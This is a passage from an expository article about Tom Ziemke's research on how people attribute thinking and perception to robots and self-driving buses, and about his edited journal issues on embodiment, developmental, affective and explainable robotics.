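| Robots have, or can have, them | 3 (5%) | 12 (18%) |

Those who said robots don't think mostly wrote that robots follow programs and lack a biological basis or consciousness. Ziemke made a similar argument in his Skövde years. The "don't know" answers are useful because earlier studies often allowed only yes or no.

Participants then rated 15 statements, such as "Thinking is a biological process", and again answered the question about robots in principle. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer. Thellman and colleagues suggest that people's positions may therefore be beliefs, which arise without a decision and resist revision, rather than "acceptances", which people adopt on purpose and adjust to new evidence.

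That reading is doubtful because the statements contained no new evidence, so someone who had adopted a position on purpose would have had no more reason to change it than someone who simply believed it. Thellman and colleagues acknowledge that the reflection phase was short and generic, and they plan more direct tests with an international sample. The study also did not examine how the same people would behave with a robot in front of them, where someone who denies that it thinks may still wait for it to notice them.

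### Robot cats and book talks

COIN also tests robots in everyday settings. For nine months before and during the coronavirus pandemic, Thunberg studied how older people with dementia in care homes in Östergötland interacted with a robot cat. The researchers also brought a robot dog because some residents didn't like cats. She recorded how residents talked to and about the robots, and interviewed staff. ELLIIT reports that the results were positive and that residents felt calmer with a purring cat on their lap. Observations and interviews can show that residents enjoyed the robots, but not that a robot calms people better than a soft toy or a visitor would.

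In the current project with children, researchers are working with schools in Norrköping to find out whether a social robot can interest 10- and 11-year-olds in books. The Swedish Research Council funds the project. Its leader is Mattias Arvola, a design researcher at Linköping who worked with Thellman and Ziemke on remote-controlled robots in 2017. In *Reading with Robots*, Jessen, Arvola and colleagues started from a marked decline in reading motivation among Swedish schoolchildren. In three phases, they designed and tested conversations about books between a robot and the children in one class.

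Two more papers appeared in 2026, according to Linköping University. One is about designing the robot together with children, and the other evaluates how usable it is for book talks in primary school. A child could find the robot easy to talk to and still read no more than before. To show an effect on motivation, the researchers would need to follow children for longer and compare them with classmates who talked about books with a teacher or a friend.

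### Buses without drivers

The perceptual belief problem also arises with machines that don't have humanoid bodies, such as self-driving buses. Cyclists often make eye contact with a driver to check that they have been seen, which is impossible if nobody is driving. Ziemke has asked whether a cyclist, a child or an older person would expect such a bus to see them and stop.

ELIN, an automated bus that ran around the university campus in Linköping at walking pace, was a convenient test case. ELLIIT funded a postdoctoral researcher in 2021 and 2022 to study how people interacted with it, in collaboration with the road and transport institute. The bus was meant to go further and eventually faster. A faster bus needs a longer distance to stop, so people's wrong guesses about what it detects would be more dangerous.

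Several of Ziemke's papers from 2023 examine these guesses. One is about whether people think self-driving cars see what human drivers see. Another is about object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. A driver who sees a child disappear behind a parked van knows that the child may come out on the other side, and the paper examines whether people assume that a self-driving car knows this too. Judging by its title, a 2024 paper found that long-term experience with automated shuttle buses shapes cyclists' attitudes to them. That would fit the learning in the Pepper experiments.

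Franziska Babel, a postdoctoral researcher partly funded by Ziemke's ELLIIT money, studies how people resolve conflicts with social robots and automated vehicles, such as when a person and a robot both try to go through a door first. Another of Ziemke's 2024 papers is about people's expectations of politeness and power when a robot jumps a queue.

### How human-like should a robot be?

Ziemke has also raised these issues in three pieces in the journal *Science Robotics*: *Understanding Robots* (2020), *Do we really want AI to be human-like?* (2022) and *Ironies of social robotics* (2024). His clearest statement of what designers should aim for is in the ELLIIT interview, where he says he wants robots and AI systems to be engaging and easy to deal with in human-like ways, without raising "unrealistic and overly human-like expectations".

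These two aims conflict because a face and a voice make a robot easier to approach but also encourage people to assume that it sees and hears as they do. The Pepper experiments suggest one solution, which is to let people watch a robot succeed or fail before they have to rely on it. This could work for a reading robot that a class meets every week, but it is less useful to a cyclist meeting an automated bus for the first time.

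In the interview, Ziemke also said he had applied for a large national research cluster on children's interaction with AI and robots, with colleagues in Lund and at a couple of other Swedish universities. It is not known whether the proposal succeeded. On 2 December 2026, Linköping University's *LiU leads cluster of excellence in robotics and AI* (2026) announced 425 million kronor over five years for a different cluster, the Robotics Institute of Sweden. The announcement does not mention Ziemke, but Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist in his department, will lead the institute. It will focus on robots that can detect and recover from their own errors, and will include researchers from the humanities and social sciences.

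## What has he edited, and what roles has he had at journals?

Between 1998 and 2021, Ziemke edited or co-edited six special issues of journals, one book and two volumes of conference proceedings. A special issue usually has a guest editor, who is responsible for that issue only. An editor-in-chief runs the whole journal, associate editors take individual manuscripts through review, and board members advise the journal.

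The author page of *Constructivist Foundations* lists Ziemke as a board member. It gives no dates for the role, but its biography describes him as a professor at Linköping, so the biography must date from 2016 or later. It is unclear whether he also held a lasting post at *Connection Science* or *Cognitive Systems Research*, which together published three of his special issues.

### Neural networks and robot learning

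In September 1998, two years before Ziemke received his doctorate, Skövde hosted the International Conference on Artificial Neural Networks, the official conference of the European Neural Network Society. He edited the proceedings with Lars Niklasson and Mikael Bodén from his computer science department. *ICANN 98* (Niklasson, Bodén and Ziemke, 1998) collects 187 papers on nearly 1,200 pages. The conference accepted 180 of 340 submissions, according to a bookseller's description, so the book is closer to a survey of the field than a narrow selection. Noel Sharkey, with whom Ziemke was already writing about robots and organisms, co-chaired the area on autonomous robotics and adaptive behaviour.

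Sharkey and Ziemke then guest-edited a 1999 issue of *Autonomous Robots* on neural networks for robot learning. Springer Professional's *Ausgabe 1/1999* (1999) lists seven items, including their introduction. Michael Herrmann and colleagues wrote about robots that work out their own location, and Pedro Martín and José Millán wrote about robot arms that learn movements from their sensors. Marco Wiering and colleagues trained soccer teams with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards.

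Two of these papers have "hidden representations" or "incomplete world models" in their titles. Ziemke's own maze experiments, published three years later, explored how far a robot could get without such representations or models, so he was willing to publish work that took a different approach from his own.

He and Sharkey also wrote the closing article of a 1998 double issue of *Connection Science* on biorobotics, *A Consideration of the Biological and Psychological Foundations of Autonomous Robotics*. In it, they warned researchers against "wishful attributions", which read more into a robot's behaviour than the science supports. The computer science bibliography dblp lists no author for the issue's editorial on its page *Connection Science, Volume 10*, so it is unclear whether they also edited the issue.

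### What does "embodied" mean?

Ziemke was the only editor of the 2002 issue of *Cognitive Systems Research* on situated and embodied cognition. Cognitive Systems Research's *New issues are now available* (2002) lists 14 papers after his four-page introduction. In one of them, Alexander Riegler discussed whether a physical body is necessary or sufficient for a cognitive system. Ziemke took that paper through review as its action editor, and the journal accepted it in October 2001, five months after receiving it. Riegler's description of cognition as a continuous process has something in common with Ziemke's idea of historical embodiment.

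Several other contributors worked on robots. Paul Vogt wrote about the physical symbol grounding problem, the question of how a robot's symbols could get their meaning from what it senses and does. This question is closely related to the dispute over Searle's Chinese room. Kerstin Dautenhahn and Tom Quick, whose earlier definition of embodiment included a granite outcrop, wrote with Bernard Ogden about socially embedded agents and robots that are aware of interaction.

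But much of the issue was about people. Hanna Risku applied situatedness to translation, Carole Sève and colleagues studied how table tennis players build up knowledge during a match, and Wolff-Michael Roth examined how gestures help people get from action to talk. Because the people they study have living bodies, researchers in these fields can leave open whether a machine could be embodied. They need to explain how a particular setting shapes what someone thinks and does.

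Ziemke, Zlatev and Frank (2007) edited *Body, Language and Mind*, a collection of 13 chapters on embodiment from linguistics, philosophy, psychology, AI and other fields. They asked whether the different notions of embodiment describe aspects of the same thing or contradict each other. Jordan Zlatev, the second editor, was the linguist whose argument for meaning in robots Ziemke had resisted. The book is the first volume of a set, and the second, from 2008, deals with how social and cultural practices shape minds, according to the publisher's page for *Body, Language and Mind*.

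Kimijima (君嶋) summarizes the argument of the editors' introduction, "The body eclectic", in a Japanese-language review, *T. Ziemke, et al. Body, Language and Mind Vol. 1*. Researchers widely agreed that cognition is embodied, but not on whether "body" meant the physical body, the biological body or the body as a person experiences it. They also disagreed about whether the body matters only in perception and action or also in abstract thought.

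To sort out these claims, the editors drew on distinctions by three researchers. One was Rafael Núñez, who separated three levels of embodiment:

- **Trivial embodiment** means that thinking depends on biological structures such as the brain. Hardly any cognitive scientist would deny this.
- **Material embodiment** means that a theory of inner processes also has to take account of how the body interacts with its environment in real time.
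- **Full embodiment** means that the body is involved in all human thought, including language and mathematics. Concepts and theories then come from bodily processes and have no separate existence in an abstract realm.

Núñez's levels describe how much of thinking depends on the body, which complements Ziemke's own five notions of what sort of body a system has. The cricket robot, for example, is good evidence for material embodiment because its behaviour depended partly on the spacing of its microphones, but it doesn't show whether arithmetic depends on the body.

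Ziemke and his co-editors hoped at least to help readers untangle and judge the existing definitions, and did not try to impose a common one. They arranged the chapters in three sections, on historical roots, body and mind, and body, language and culture. The first section opens with Mark Johnson and Tim Rohrer's chapter on American pragmatism, followed by Alan Costall's on the psychologist James Gibson. It closes with Lindblom and Ziemke's chapter on embodiment and social interaction.

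### Thinking as rehearsed movement

Ziemke wrote another chapter with Henrik Svensson and Lindblom, which Kimijima describes in detail. They argued that many higher mental abilities reuse the neural circuits for perceiving and acting, without any outward movement. The same idea underlies Hesslow's simulation hypothesis and the robot that drove blind, but the chapter's evidence comes from people.

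In one of the experiments they cite, Victor Frak and colleagues asked people to imagine gripping a cup of water with their fingers in given positions, and to say whether it would be easy, difficult or impossible to pour the water into another container. People rated the grips they would actually use as easy, and they took longer to answer when they judged the task harder. They seemed to be trying out the movement in their heads.

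Guang Yue and Kelly Cole found that repeatedly imagining a muscle contraction increased people's strength by up to 22%, compared with 30% for real training. Svensson, Lindblom and Ziemke say this is because the imagined contractions exercised some of the same neural structures as real ones. Brain scans support this, since many areas involved in planning and carrying out movements are also active when people imagine them.

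This is strong evidence about imagined movement, where the motor system is most likely to play a part. The chapter also covers mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. Full embodiment would need more evidence, because a shared circuit for gripping a cup doesn't show that people use their bodies to understand a proof.

The chapter also fits awkwardly with Ziemke's strictest notion of embodiment. If cognition is embodied because it reuses circuits for sensing and acting, then the body's physical nature is not decisive, and a robot could in principle meet the requirement. Ziemke could hold both views by treating the reuse of circuits as necessary but not sufficient for a mind.

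### Robots that develop

Ziemke and Luc Berthouze wrote the editorial for the December 2003 issue of *Connection Science*, on epigenetic robotics, so they presumably edited the issue too. Researchers in this field use robots to model how increasingly complex mental abilities emerge from physical and social interaction, as they do in children. Their main aim may be to understand the brain or to build better robots.

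dblp's *Connection Science, Volume 15* lists seven papers after the editorial, beginning with a 40-page survey of the field by Max Lungarella and colleagues. György Gergely asked what a robot should learn from an infant. Yukie Nagai and colleagues modelled joint attention, in which two individuals attend to the same thing. Matthew Schlesinger and Paul Casey simulated where infants look when they see something impossible happen, and tested the model.

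Berthouze and Ziemke held that such models should offer possible explanations of the existing data and be accurate under constraints that apply to real development. Berthouze and Metta (2005) repeated this standard in *Epigenetic robotics*, their introduction to a later special issue of *Cognitive Systems Research*. Ziemke was one of the issue's 18 reviewers.

Two papers in that later issue illustrate the standard. In one, Petra Björne and Christian Balkenius modelled how children with and without autism shift their attention between sights and sounds. Their model reproduced the results for both groups with only one setting changed between them. This explanation is simple, though a different model might fit the same results equally well.

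Christopher Prince and George Hollich wrote a program to detect when sounds and movements happen together. It performed at levels similar to infants', but its performance differed notably from theirs in places, especially on the hardest of five tasks. These differences are useful because they show where the program may be missing something that infants do.

### Emotion and artificial animals

In 2010, Ziemke, Robert Lowe and Anthony Morse introduced an issue of *Connection Science* on affective robotics, which uses robots to model emotion and motivation. It appeared a few months after the ICEA project on the same subject ended. The issue had three papers after the editorial, according to dblp's *Connection Science, Volume 22*. Ernesto Burattini and Silvia Rossi wrote about emotional adaptation in robots. Marco Mirolli and colleagues examined how the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear,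 helps regulate the body as well as behaviour.

Lowe and Ziemke wrote the longest paper themselves, about the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people choose cards from four decks. Two of the decks offer large wins but lose money over time. Damasio and his colleagues had used the task to argue that bodily reactions steer people away from these decks before they can say what is wrong with them. Lowe and Ziemke modelled the task as a dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities that change continuously and influence one another. They presented this as a step towards a method for studying such decisions with robots.

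Ziemke's second volume of proceedings came from a conference on the simulation of adaptive behaviour, held in Odense, Denmark, in August 2012. The call for papers, *Reminder* (2012), lists him, Balkenius and John Hallam as conference chairs. The three also edited the book, *From Animals to Animats 12* (2012). An animat is a simulated or robotic animal.

They selected 22 full papers and 22 posters from 66 submissions. The volume opened with a section on method, and the first paper was "Natural and Artificial Systems: Compare, Model or Engineer?" by Kelly Vassie and Giuseppe Morlino. Ziemke had been concerned with that choice since he first asked whether a robot could have a mind or only be a model of one. He also contributed a paper on modelling how animals and robots walk.

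### Can a computer construct its own reality?

Riegler and Ziemke (2013) are the listed editors of *Computational approaches to constructivism*, a special issue of *Constructivist Foundations*. Constructivism is the view that people and animals build up their reality from experience rather than simply copying it from the outside world. The biologist and cognitive scientist John Stewart wrote the introduction with the two editors. The issue has 42 items, including commentaries on the papers and the authors' responses.

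In *Computation, cognition and constructivism*, Riegler, Stewart and Ziemke (2013) noted that constructivists mostly appealed to their readers' intuitions and had made little use of formal models. They raised the practical problem of whether anyone could turn constructivist concepts into working programs, and whether such programs would advance the theory or merely apply it. They also raised the conceptual problem of whether computation is compatible with constructivism at all.

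The answer to the second problem depends heavily on what counts as computation. If computation requires symbols whose meaning a programmer has fixed in advance, a program cannot construct its own reality from scratch. If any orderly change of internal states counts, the conflict disappears, but then almost everything computes. The loosest notion of embodiment has the same weakness.

A program could still be useful even if the strict view is right. It could simulate an organism that constructs its reality without constructing one itself, much as a simulated storm doesn't get anything wet. Researchers could then check whether a simulation based on a constructivist theory produces the behaviour the theory is supposed to explain.

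### Making robots understandable

Ziemke's most recent special issue, on explainable robots, appeared in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in July 2021. He edited it with Maartje de Graaf, Anca Dragan and Bertram Malle, with whom he had organized a workshop on the subject in 2018. In the workshop's abstract, *Explainable Robotic Systems*, the four argued that people may trust robots too much or too little because they draw the wrong conclusions from how robots behave. They said designers should therefore study these conclusions and build robots whose behaviour leads people to more accurate ones.

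In the journal's announcement, *New Issue ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction 10(3)*, Young (2021) lists seven papers after the introduction. Some deal with explanation through movement alone. Jakob Reinhardt and colleagues noted that a robot that simply stops is bad at showing that it is giving way, so they tested movements that might make this clearer, such as backing off. Ajung Moon and colleagues designed hesitation gestures for when a person and a robot both need the same thing.

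Among the other contributors, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz argued in *Explaining In Time* that a social robot may have to explain the causes of its action, its purpose and the norms that justify it. If a delivery robot stops in a doorway, for instance, the cause might be that its sensors detected someone, the purpose might be to avoid a collision, and the norm might be that people go first. All three have to match how the system works, since a plausible story made up afterwards would mislead people.

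Thellman and Ziemke contributed their paper on the perceptual belief problem, which can undermine even an accurate explanation. If the delivery robot says it stopped "for the person in the doorway", a passer-by it never detected may think the robot means them.

Bob Schadenberg and colleagues agreed that unpredictable behaviour can make a robot difficult to deal with, but pointed out that some unpredictability may keep people engaged. A robot that entertains children may need to surprise them occasionally, while a cyclist would prefer an automated bus to always behave predictably.
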